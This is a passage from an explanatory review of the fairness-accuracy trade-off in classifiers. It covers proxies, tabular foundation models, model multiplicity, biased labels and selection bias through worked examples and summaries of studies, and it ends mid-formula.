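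Proxy strength is a poor guide on its own, because strong proxies create a gap between predictions for men and women only if the outcome also differs by sex. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) trained a neural network to predict sex from the other features in census data from Alabama. It was 91% accurate on the public health coverage data and 77% accurate on the income data. But predictions of health coverage hardly differed between men and women to begin with, so the fairness methods lowered accuracy without necessarily making the predictions fairer.

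The accuracy of guessing the group can also mislead. For race in a diabetes survey, accuracy was 80% and the F1 score was 89%. Always guessing a group that makes up 80% of the people would give the same figures, so the features may contain no information about race. The sAUC avoids this problem because always guessing the larger group gives 0.5.

Kenfack and colleagues also varied the sample size within each dataset, from 100 to 5,000 labeled records. Accuracy rose substantially with sample size, especially when samples were small, while the gap between groups widened slightly and then leveled off at about 700 records. A method that discards records to improve fairness is therefore likely to lose more accuracy on a small dataset than on a large one.

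*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that fairness was harder to achieve on COMPAS than on larger datasets and suggests the small sample of 6,172 records as a possible reason. Yang and colleagues suggested much the same for attribute-blind classifiers. Shrinking Adult to the same size and repeating the experiment would test this explanation. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) finds a trade-off on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and the medical survey, though the German Credit results were erratic. The accuracy loss depended on how far the ordinary model was from the fairness target, so a dataset may look easy only because its initial gap was small.

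Chen and colleagues also conclude that fairness methods do worse when one label is much more common than the other. The methods did best on COMPAS, where 54.5% of people have the more common label, and worst on the bank data, where 87.3% do. Part of this difference may come from how the methods were judged. To count as a good trade-off, a method had to beat a simple baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the more common label. If a classifier is 90% accurate on the bank data, replacing every prediction closes the gap between groups and lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points. On COMPAS, the same step lowers the accuracy of a 67% accurate classifier by more than 12 points, so a fairness method can lose much more accuracy there and still pass.

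### Small differences over five datasets

In November 2025, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues reported in *FAIRPLAI* that fairness constraints changed accuracy by at most 0.06 on five datasets. They tested logistic regression, nearest neighbors, random forests and naive Bayes, and imposed fairness either during training or by adjusting thresholds afterwards. Accuracy fell slightly on Adult, COMPAS and a set of Portuguese student records, and did not change on an HIV drug trial or a diabetes survey. They concluded that fairness need not substantially reduce accuracy.

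But 0.06 is 6 percentage points, which is not always small. The ordinary model in their experiments was 80% accurate on Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate. Losing 6 points there would make the model less accurate than that constant prediction. The accuracy comparison also does not measure how much the constraints narrowed the gaps, or cover removing sensitive information from the inputs. Accuracy fell much further when Sanchez and colleagues also required differential privacy, but the privacy noise can explain that drop even if the fairness constraints did not reduce accuracy.

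Langenberg, Ma and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making* that fairness and accuracy may even benefit each other. They studied logistic regression on COMPAS and on data about law students, using reweighing and other changes to the training data. Their finding is compatible with the theory if the original models were below the trade-off curve, but two datasets and one type of classifier are a narrow basis for a general rule.

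### Why the classifier's flexibility matters

Deleting the sensitive attribute can reduce a simple classifier's accuracy but leave a flexible one's unchanged. In the earlier example of two tests, half the women get two high results and half get two low ones. Every man gets one high and one low result, and the high one is equally likely to be on either test. If half the applicants are women, and 80% of women and 40% of men would repay regardless of their results, the best rule that uses sex approves all the women and none of the men, and is 70% accurate.

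After the lender deletes sex, a decision tree can check whether the two results match, so it makes exactly the same decisions as before and is still 70% accurate. A linear rule adds up weighted results, so it cannot pick out matching pairs. The best it can do is refuse men with one of the two patterns, which gives 65% accuracy. Deletion therefore lowers the linear rule's accuracy by 5 points and leaves the tree's unchanged, but the tree still approves every woman and no man, while the linear rule approves half the men.

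A simple classifier can also hide the accuracy lost by removing sensitive information. In the example from Dwork and colleagues, a linear model could not make full use of group membership even when it was included as an input.

Flexible classifiers can undo other interventions besides deletion. The Correlation Remover, for example, implements orthogonalization, the method described earlier that equalizes the groups' averages. Suppose years of schooling are whole numbers, the groups are equally large and men average 0.4 years more. The method lowers every man's value by 0.2 and raises every woman's by 0.2, so 12 years becomes 11.8 for a man and 12.2 for a woman. This removes the correlation, but the decimals now reveal everyone's sex. A tree with enough splits can use the decimals, but logistic regression cannot because it gives schooling a single weight.

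Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* that the Correlation Remover worked best with logistic regression and made the predictions of XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, much less fair. In the 2025 experiments, the Correlation Remover raised the accuracy of guessing sex in the Alabama income data from 77% to 100%, and the gap in income predictions nearly doubled. When Kenfack and colleagues transformed only the training records, the accuracy of the guesses fell to 54% and the predictions became fairer than with no intervention.

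Chen and colleagues found a smaller difference between classifiers. The fairness methods achieved a good trade-off in 39% of runs with logistic regression and 27% with random forests. With random forests, the methods more often improved performance but reduced fairness. Both got worse in a similar share of runs for all seven models.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The user gives it labeled records and the cases to predict, and it makes the predictions without further training. Kenfack and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, with older classifiers on 120 census tasks and on 12 tasks from other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. No classifier in the table had access to a person's group when making a prediction. The gaps are differences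 between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Accuracy, census tasks | Gap, census tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | Gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 71.6% | 10.6 | 73.2% | 6.5 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 78.6% | 10.2 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 79.3% | 9.7 |
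| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 12.0 | 79.6% | 10.1 |
| FairTFM, weak fairness setting | 72.9% | 7.7 | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, strong fairness setting | 68.8% | 5.9 | 70.8% | 1.1 |

The foundation models were the most accurate on both sets of tasks. On the census tasks they also had the widest gaps, though only about 1.4 points wider than those of logistic regression. On the other tasks that difference disappeared. Their lead in accuracy may be smaller in practice, because the older classifiers ran with default settings.

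Kenfack and colleagues trained a foundation model, FairTFM, to be fair. They generated 300,000 artificial tables, chose a random column in each as the sensitive attribute, and trained the network against an adversary trained to predict that column. At its weak setting, FairTFM was about 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5 on both sets of tasks. Most of that loss may be due to FairTFM's much smaller network rather than to fairness. In a test on ten tasks, an ordinary network with the same design and training was about as accurate as FairTFM at the weak setting but had wider fairness gaps. At the strong setting, FairTFM was clearly less accurate than the ordinary network.

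On income data from Alabama, XGBoost could predict the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the original features, but only 0.542 from the features FairTFM produced at its strong setting. At the weak setting, the AUC for predicting income fell from 0.834 to 0.805. The ordinary network, without fairness training, had already lowered it to 0.823, so fairness training accounts for 0.018 of the 0.029 drop.

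Another approach needs less computation because it leaves the foundation model alone and changes the labeled records it receives. In 2025, Kenfack and colleagues trained a second model to guess each person's group, and kept only the records for which that model could not rule out either group with 95% confidence. On Adult, this cut TabPFN's gap in positive predictions from 17.0 points to 5.5, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%. That 3.6-point loss is at the high end of the roughly 2.7 to 3.6 points that Kamiran and Calders's formulas give for achieving the same reduction by reversing predictions at random. Unlike random reversal, however, this method does not need each person's sex to make decisions. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the smaller number of records left for the model to learn from.

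### How the measures change the ranking

A method can look harmless or harmful depending on the fairness measure. One post-processing method in Chen's comparison reverses uncertain predictions in favor of the disadvantaged group. The researchers tuned one version to equalize positive predictions between groups. It worsened both fairness and accuracy in 1.3% of runs when they judged fairness by that measure, and in 22.6% when they used the average gap in true and false positive rates. Across all the methods, these two measures usually changed together, with a correlation of 0.87, while the gap in error rates tended weakly to change in the opposite direction.

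The choice of performance measure can change a method's rank just as much. A version of the same method tuned to equalize true positive rates had an average rank of 2 for balanced accuracy and 11 for ordinary accuracy. The choice matters most for datasets with a rare label, where a method can find more of the rare cases but also raise many false alarms.

The contrast is even sharper for XGBoost. On the 12 tasks outside the census data, Kenfack and colleagues trained it under a demographic parity constraint using a method that randomly combines several classifiers. In the version with the smallest gap, accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%, and the gap narrowed from 10.0 points to 6.2. But AUC fell from 0.803 to 0.695, because the random combination no longer produces reliable scores. A lender that only needs yes-or-no decisions would lose almost no accuracy, but one that ranks applicants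 for a limited number of loans could end up with a much worse ranking.

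## Why some datasets show no cost

Imposing a fairness constraint or removing sensitive data can leave measured accuracy unchanged for several reasons. The sensitive information may still be in the data, or the test may have been too small to detect a loss. The original classifier may already have been nearly fair, the deleted features may have been redundant or noisy, or the decisions that changed may have involved people with almost equal scores. A fairer model may be just as accurate as the original, or the original may have been so poor that both accuracy and fairness could improve. All of these can happen even if every recorded label is correct. They have different implications, so an analyst needs tests to tell them apart.

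### Nothing was removed, or the test was too small

Deleting a column changes no decisions if proxies let the classifier make the same predictions. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) cites two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone, even though the explanations pointed to gender for one model and to income and tax payments for the other. The paper also discusses proposals to exclude nonviolent arrests from the criminal records that risk assessment tools use. The predictions may stay the same after this change, although people who propose it seem to expect smaller racial disparities.

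An analyst can check whether proxies are hiding the cost by counting the people whose predictions change when the attribute is removed and measuring the proxy strength (sAUC) of the remaining features. If few predictions change and the sAUC is near 0.5, the attribute probably had little effect on decisions. If the sAUC is high, the analyst can remove the strongest proxies and again compare models with and without the attribute. If the attribute now improves accuracy, the proxies had been supplying the same information.

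A small test set can also hide a real loss. Suppose removal lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, the test set has 200 people, and exactly one of the two classifiers is correct for 10% of them. McNemar's test would detect the loss only about 15% of the time. If the measured loss were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from a 4.4-point gain to a 4.4-point loss. Reporting that interval is more informative than reporting that the difference was not significant.

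### The classifier was already nearly fair

A fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the unconstrained classifier already almost satisfies it. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, closing a 2-point gap between two groups of equal size lowers even a perfect classifier's accuracy by only 1 point.

The gap can be small even when the data contain strong proxies, if the label and the sensitive attribute depend on different features. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women have good payment records, the lender approves exactly those people, and the data also include height. Height predicts sex well, so the sAUC is high. But it does not help predict repayment, so deleting it changes neither accuracy nor the approval rates.

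An analyst can test for this by measuring the original classifier's gap, with a confidence interval, before any intervention. The analyst can also check how well the classifier's score alone predicts the group. In this example the AUC for that prediction would be 0.5, because men and women have the same distribution of scores. A finding of no loss of accuracy on such a dataset is genuine, but it doesn't show how much closing a wide gap would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

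### The deleted features were redundant or noisy

Models that use different features can be equally accurate. Black and colleagues argue that this supports laws against using race or sex in lending, because lenders may find other features that predict repayment just as well. Accuracy may not fall until the analyst removes all the features that carry the same information, as in the earlier example of an employer's name and job sector.

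Deleting a noisy feature can even raise accuracy. Suppose a lender has records from 100 districts, with 10 past borrowers in each, and the true repayment rate is 60% everywhere. A classifier that ignores the district approves everyone and is 60% accurate. Another classifier refuses everyone in districts where fewer than half of the past borrowers repaid, and approves everyone elsewhere. About 17 districts will fall below half by chance, and the classifier will be only 40% accurate there. Its overall accuracy is about 56.7%, so deleting the district raises accuracy by about 3.3 points.

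With 100 past borrowers per district, the gain would shrink to about 0.3 points. An analyst can therefore test for overfitting by repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of training data and seeing whether the gain from deleting the feature shrinks. The analyst can also shuffle the feature's values among the training records and retrain the model. If the retrained model does as well on new data as the original, the feature was adding nothing useful.

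### People near the cut-off can change places

An organization with a limited number of places can replace people just above the cut-off in one group with people just below it in another. Suppose an agency can help 500 people, and 500 people in each of two groups need help. The agency selects 180 people who need help from group 1 and 130 from group 2, so precision is 62% and the true positive rates are 36% and 26%. The last 50 people chosen from group 1 each have a 52% chance of needing help, and the next 50 in group 2 each have a 50% chance. Replacing the first 50 with the second brings both true positive rates to about 31% and lowers precision by only 0.2 points. If the next people in group 2 each had only a 20% chance, the agency would have to replace about 69 people, and precision would fall by 4.4 points.

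Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found very small losses in four real problems. These are the problems in which the same team tested deleting the sensitive attribute, as described earlier. Here they removed no features. They trained ordinary models and afterwards adjusted how many people or cases to select from each group:

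1. Train many models on older records, and use them to score a more recent set with known outcomes.
2. Rank each group by score. For each person, calculate the share of the group's positive cases found by that point in the ranking.
3. Merge the rankings in order of that share and take the first k people. This equalizes the true positive rates and determines each group's number of places.
4. Retrain the models on the more recent records, score a later set, and fill each group's places with its highest scorers.

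| Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places (k) | Test periods | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail, Johnson County | 12% | 500 | 10 | 0.84 |
| Housing violation, San Jose | 43% | 500 | 9 | 0.47 |
| Student not returning to school, El Salvador | 25% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.71 |
| School project not fully funded, DonorsChoose | 24% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.83 |

The models were useful before the adjustment, with precision more than four times the base rate in Johnson County and about twice the base rate in the other problems. But the favored group's true positive rate was higher than the other group's by 50% in Johnson County and by as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities and never changed precision by more than 1 percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. The small size of these changes is better evidence that the adjustment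 did not reduce precision than the high p-values, which would be weak evidence alone because each problem had only 5 to 10 test periods.

Rodolfa and colleagues also adjusted a large set of models for a single period in Johnson County. Precision fell by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. When they distinguished three racial groups, the adjustment brought the true positive rates of Black and white people close together, but the results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population, varied more over time.

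They suggest that the losses were small because places were scarce. The cut-off was therefore high, and many people on both sides of it had positive labels. They did not test this explanation directly, but an analyst could do so by comparing the people the adjustment adds with those it drops. If about the same share of each group turns out to need help, swapping them explains the small losses.

The same mechanism applies when a classifier uses a threshold of ½, because changing predictions for people near the threshold reduces accuracy the least. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) searched for the set of changes that would equalize positive predictions with the smallest loss of accuracy. The loss was less than half a percentage point on German Credit and a health dataset with 184,308 records, and slightly more than 2 points on Adult. They calculated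 these losses from estimated probabilities rather than actual outcomes, so the figures depend on how accurate those estimates are. Estimates from a second type of model gave similar results.

### Objections about scarce places and chosen measures

The findings of Rodolfa and colleagues may not hold for organizations with more resources. A longer list reaches people with lower scores, among whom positive cases are rarer, so closing the gap may require more exchanges. Rodolfa and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the loss of accuracy could be greater if the features predict the outcome much less well for one group. They also point out that scarce places are very common in public policy. In Johnson County, they varied the length of the list and found essentially the same precision with and without the adjustment at every length they tried. This is reassuring for similar programs,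 but it is a result from one problem and may not apply to a lender that approves most applicants.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, conclude from earlier research that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy when base rates differ, while equalizing error rates often reduces it only slightly. Rodolfa and colleagues equalized only true positive rates, so their results do not show that demographic parity would have little effect on accuracy. They justify their choice by arguing that missing people in need is the most important error for programs that offer help. They evaluated models by precision. Once the dataset and the number of places are fixed, they point out, precision also determines the overall true positive rate and accuracy, so a model that is best on one of these measures is best on all three. They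 leave other fairness measures, and combinations of them, to future research.

Equalizing true positive rates can also reduce accuracy, as Hou and Zhang showed on artificial data for classifiers that cannot use group membership. The adjustment by Rodolfa and colleagues uses group membership to decide how many places each group receives. Their results therefore support adjusting selections after training but provide little evidence about removing information. When the same team tried removing information, the disparities remained.

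### Equally accurate models can differ in fairness

Black and colleagues use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where several equally accurate models work differently or make different predictions. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 25 of each would repay. One model wrongly refuses 10 women and wrongly approves 10 men, so it approves 35 men and 15 women. Another wrongly refuses 5 men and 5 women and wrongly approves 5 men and 5 women, so it approves 25 of each. Both models are 80% accurate, so a lender that switches from the first to the second closes a 40-point gap in approval rates without losing accuracy.

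This freedom shrinks as models approach the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Black and colleagues prove that the models' predictions must then converge, except for people who are equally likely to have either outcome. Real models are usually far enough from that accuracy for their predictions to differ. More complex models can differ more, because small changes in the training data affect them more strongly.

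Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured how much models differ when the training data vary at random (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). They trained three types of model on samples of 3,000 records from each of three datasets: Adult, Folktables employment data from Alabama, and mortgage applications from New York. For each dataset and model type, the gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the fairest model could lower accuracy by about 5 points.

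A typical search would achieve less than the 20-point range suggests, because that range covers the extremes of 225,000 models for each combination. The standard deviation of the gap was about 1 to 2 points in eight of the nine combinations. Hays and colleagues also expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

A sound test of this explanation needs fresh data, because a model may have the smallest measured gap by chance. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, retrained models on random resamples, chose the one out of 100 with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. They measured utility as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. On Adult, the chosen random forest had a gap about 1 point smaller than the average forest, and its utility was 1.2 points higher. The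 chosen logistic regression model had a gap 1.7 points smaller, but its utility was 1.9 points lower. On German Credit, no change was statistically significant, which they attribute to the small sample and the tiny initial gap.

Choosing among models at random can help, but a deliberate search does better. Dai and colleagues found that randomly chosen models were far less fair than the fairest model of similar accuracy. In Johnson County, however, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so Rodolfa and colleagues could not have removed the disparity just by picking the fairest model.

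### How long a company should search

Multiplicity matters in US law because of the rule on less discriminatory alternatives described earlier. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a company defending a model with a disparate impact should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want new regulations to require such searches. Skeptics object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer.

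Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they also show that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one. If the law ignored trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the very best model would be a weak excuse.

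Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop retraining. After t models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than the best so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

with probability at least 1 − α, however long the search lasts. The next model cannot narrow the gap by more than the whole gap, so multiplying this chance by the best gap so far gives an upper limit on the expected improvement. The company stops when that limit is too small to justify training another model. If the best gap is 5 points, α is 0.05 and the company would continue only for an expected improvement of 0.1 points, it can stop after about 450 models.

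This limit is cautious. In the experiments, the true expected improvement fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. However, the guarantee for finite data requires an extra assumption, and the limit failed more often than the intended 5%, which Hays and colleagues attribute to the artificial design of their experiments. The rule also covers only one way of searching, and a company could find a better alternative by collecting different features.

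### A poor baseline leaves room to improve both

Different base rates make a trade-off unavoidable only for a very good classifier. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original classifier's utility is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (base rate₁ − base rate₂)

Here group 1 has the higher base rate, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels, and λ is the weight on false positives. If each group has 500 people, the base rates are 55% and 45%, and λ is 1, the limit is 0.9. A classifier reaches it with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and few real classifiers are that good. But the proof allows rules that use everyone's true label, so the fairer rule may be impossible to find from the available features. The theorem shows that different base rates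 alone do not make a trade-off inevitable, and Laufer and colleagues caution against concluding more than that.

Property tax assessment is an example of a weak baseline, although it predicts values rather than classes. Suppose two houses of the same size sell for $100,000 and $300,000, and an assessor who knows only their size values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper house then pays twice the proper tax, and the other owner pays two-thirds of it. If the assessor uses neighborhood data to revise the values to $120,000 and $280,000, the assessments become more accurate and fairer.

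Smith and colleagues found that 98% of US counties overtaxed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. They compared models that used three property features with models that used up to 12 more. Adding features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and improved both in 907 of those. The three-feature models were deliberately simple, which left plenty of room for improvement.

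A second experiment started from the counties' actual assessments and added public Census data about neighborhoods. In most counties, the added data did not significantly change both measures, but in 238 of 1,619 it did. Both measures improved in 229 of those counties, and the other 9 had a trade-off. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because it shows improvement over the assessments that counties use.

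The way Smith and colleagues measure fairness helps to explain why the two goals agree so often. For one of their measures, if two models have the same average error, the change in fairness is proportional to

(increase in the variance of the assessments) + (decrease in the mean squared error)

Models with little information assess most homes too close to the average. Better information spreads the assessments out and reduces the errors, so both terms are positive. A perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly fair by this measure, but it would not generally satisfy demographic parity.

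An analyst can test whether a weak baseline explains a result by improving the unrestricted model with better tuning, a more flexible method or more features, and then repeating the comparison. If the restriction now lowers accuracy, the earlier result reflected the poor baseline. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already do nearly as well as possible. Greater accuracy can also make taxes less fair if it mainly benefits owners of expensive homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct errors and still shift the tax burden toward cheaper homes.

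## When the recorded labels are themselves biased

If the recorded labels are wrong more often for one group, a classifier can match those labels less often while predicting the correct ones more often. Whether this happens depends on what kind of errors the labels contain and how common they are, which researchers usually cannot determine from the data alone. For some kinds of bias, researchers have proved that a fairness constraint leads to the classifier that is most accurate on the correct labels. There is little evidence from real labels, because few datasets contain both a biased label and a more accurate one.

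*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples of label bias and selection bias. Label bias affected a widely used US health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Selection bias may have affected a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, which relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens were more likely to report foreigners, the data contained too many foreign fraudsters and too few Dutch ones.

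### The same two classifiers, scored twice

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past employees, 500 from each of two groups. In each group, 150 people scored high on an entrance test, 200 scored in the middle and 150 scored low. In both groups, 90% of the high scorers, 60% of the middle scorers and 10% of the low scorers did the job well. But the labels are ratings by managers, who rated 20% of group 2's good performers at each score level as poor. The recorded success rates in group 2 are therefore 72%, 48% and 8%.

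If a classifier trained on these ratings can use the group, it selects people with high or middle results from group 1, but only those with high results from group 2. If it can't use the group, it selects people with middle results from both groups, because their average success rate in these ratings is 54%.

| Classifier | Accuracy by the ratings | Accuracy by true performance | Gap in hiring rates |
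|---|---|---|---|
| With the group | 74.0% | 74.0% | 40 points |
| Without the group | 73.2% | 78.0% | 0 points |

Deleting the group attribute lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points when measured against the managers' ratings, but raises it by 4 points when measured against true performance. Testing on unaltered data does not reveal this gain, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Deletion removes the bias here only because the test result is not a proxy for the group. When there are strong proxies, a classifier can still learn the managers' bias, as Ceccon and colleagues found.

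### When a fairness constraint finds the best classifier

Mislabeling a random share of a group's positive cases does not change the true positive rate. In the example, the classifier that uses the group hires half of group 2's good performers, whether the employer counts all 270 of them or only the 216 whom managers rated as good. The employer can therefore use the biased ratings to measure the gap in true positive rates correctly. Among rules with equal true positive rates, the one that agrees best with the ratings hires everyone with a high or middle result, and this is also the best rule by true performance.

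*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier in a wide range of such cases, assuming that this classifier selects the same share of each group and errs equally often in both. The proof also covers missing records, which can do even more damage than wrong labels. Suppose two-thirds of the people whom the best classifier would select are truly positive, but only a third of the disadvantaged group's positive cases reach the dataset. Of every nine people it would select from that group, six are positive, but the data contain only two of them, along with all three negatives. An ordinary classifier therefore rejects the whole group. Under equal opportunity, a classifier could reject the whole group only if it also rejected everyone in the other group.

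Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that in this setting recovery happens exactly when two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₁(1 − 2ν) − δβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₀ − δβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and δ is the best classifier's error rate. β₁ and β₀ are the shares of that group's positive and negative cases that reach the dataset, and ν is the share of its positive cases in the dataset that are wrongly labelled negative. The conditions are also sufficient if the error rate varies from person to person but never exceeds δ, provided the groups' true base rates are equal.

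In the employer's data, the error rate for middle results, δ, is 0.4, ν is 0.2, and no records are missing. The conditions hold as long as group 2 makes up less than five-sixths of the employees. If group 2 is larger, its false labels outweigh group 1's correct ones, and the constrained classifier rejects people with middle results in both groups.

The right fairness constraint depends on the type of bias. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out which fairness requirements a classifier trained on biased data still meets on correct data. The first three rows of the table give their results, and the last row combines results from Blum and Stangl and from Favier and colleagues.

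| Error in the data | Requirements that still hold | Requirements that generally fail |
|---|---|---|
| False negative labels in the disadvantaged group | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
| False positive labels in the advantaged group | Demographic parity, equal false positive rates | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Features that underrate the disadvantaged group | None in general | All |
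| Missing positive cases in the disadvantaged group | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Demographic parity |

Equalized odds fails in the employer's example because the managers' errors inflate group 2's apparent false positive rate. If the employer hires everyone with a high or middle result, the false positive rate based on true performance is 41% in both groups. The rate based on the managers' ratings is 41% in group 1 but 51% in group 2, so a rule that treats the groups identically looks unfair.

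A classifier trained on biased labels can satisfy a fairness constraint and still make worse decisions than it would with correct labels. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that false negative labels in the disadvantaged group raise the thresholds for both groups under demographic parity or equal opportunity, which lowers the organization's profit. Using no constraint can be worse. When they simulated such errors in credit score data, an unconstrained, profit-maximizing lender excluded all Black applicants even at fairly low error rates, while every fairness constraint they tested prevented this. When they changed labels in the Adult and German Credit datasets, the constrained classifiers were sometimes more accurate than the unconstrained one.

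These results assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true label. Suppose the managers make the same number of mistakes, but only about people with middle results. The classifier that uses the group still hires only half of group 2's good performers, but it appears to hire 62.5% of them when judged by the managers' ratings, so the employer would underestimate the gap.

### When people are missing from the data

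Now suppose the ratings are correct, but a third of group 2's good performers left for other jobs before their first rating, so the employer has no record of them. Hiring everyone with a high or middle result would select 70% of group 1 but 65% of the people on record from group 2. To reach demographic parity on these data, the employer would have to hire some people from group 2 with low results or turn away some people from group 1 with high or middle results.

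Favier and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If selection bias harms one group and not the other, the correct model has a gap in positive predictions on the biased data, even if the true base rates are equal. The only exception is when the features carry no information about the label in the affected group. A method that closes the gap on the biased data therefore overcorrects.

Reweighing suits this kind of bias because it multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant, which reverses the effect of the missing records. In the example with missing employees, it gives people with high results the same odds of good performance in both groups, 7.5 to 1. With the managers' false ratings, it gives them odds of 7.2 to 1 in group 1 and 3.2 to 1 in group 2. Reweighing therefore assumes selection bias, although organizations may use it to try to correct false labels.

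### Experiments with clean labels

Wick and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data in *Unlocking fairness* (2019). According to Favier and colleagues, Wick's team generated data in which the label was independent of the group, then added increasing amounts of label or selection bias. They trained an ordinary classifier, a reweighed one and two with a penalty on the gap in positive predictions between groups, and evaluated all four against both biased and clean labels. On the clean labels, fairness and the F1 score rose together.

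Under selection bias, all the fairness methods failed except one, which calculated its penalty on a separate, unbiased, unlabeled sample. The gap in that sample was the true one, so the method did not overshoot. Favier and colleagues are inconsistent about reweighing, reporting both that it overshot and that it addressed selection bias as predicted.

As label bias grew, the ordinary classifier's accuracy against the biased labels first fell, then rose again. When the bias is extreme, group membership alone predicts the recorded label well, so high accuracy on such data mostly reflects how well the classifier has learned the bias.

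Favier and colleagues ran their own simulation ten times, using random forests and other fairness methods. Adversarial training worked best against label bias but did poorly against selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighing did worse than expected even under selection bias. They suspect that it has only a weak effect on random forests, which fits Ionescu and colleagues' finding that it affects tree-based models less. Quantile repair worked well under both kinds of bias, perhaps because it repairs features one at a time and the features in these data were independent of each other given the group and label.

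A test on real people needs two labels for each person, one that may be biased and one that records the actual outcome. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset of 856 school students that has both. Volunteers guessed whether each student would succeed after seeing some facts about them, and the dataset also records whether the student did. They trained neural networks on the guesses, using several fairness methods at various strengths and five random splits of the data. As the predictions became fairer, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the outcomes. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes, so the usual test, which ranks methods using the potentially biased labels, would have favored the wrong ones.

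This is the most direct evidence that the recorded trade-off can be misleading, but it comes from one small dataset. A fifth of it is about 170 students, too few to reliably distinguish methods that differ by a few points. Guesses by outsiders may also be more biased than the records of a bank or hospital, and the actual outcomes probably contain some bias too. On Folktables, where Defrance and colleagues had only the recorded labels, performance generally fell as they tightened the fairness requirement.

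### What the data can and cannot reveal

Favier and colleagues derive tests of whether bias could have produced a given dataset. In one of their examples, 71% of the men and 27% of the women have positive labels. No man with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label, and every man with a doctorate does. If someone had changed men's labels at random, there would be exceptions to this pattern, so the men's true rate must be 71%. The same reasoning puts the women's true rate between 27% and 41%. So if the true rates are equal, random label errors cannot explain the gap.

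But the same data also fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to have a positive true label. At every level of education, the women's recorded rate is two-thirds of the men's, as we would see if someone had recorded a third of the women's positive labels as negative. The test rules out one explanation but cannot show that the other is true.

Selection bias is even harder to test. No dataset could refute an assumption of equal base rates, because some pattern of missing records can explain any observed gap. All these tests also require exact probabilities, which a real sample only approximates.

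### Ideal data and fair worlds

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, locate the bias in the features. They assume correct labels but features that separate positive from negative cases less well in one group. They measure this separability by Chernoff information:

C = −min log Σₓ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ

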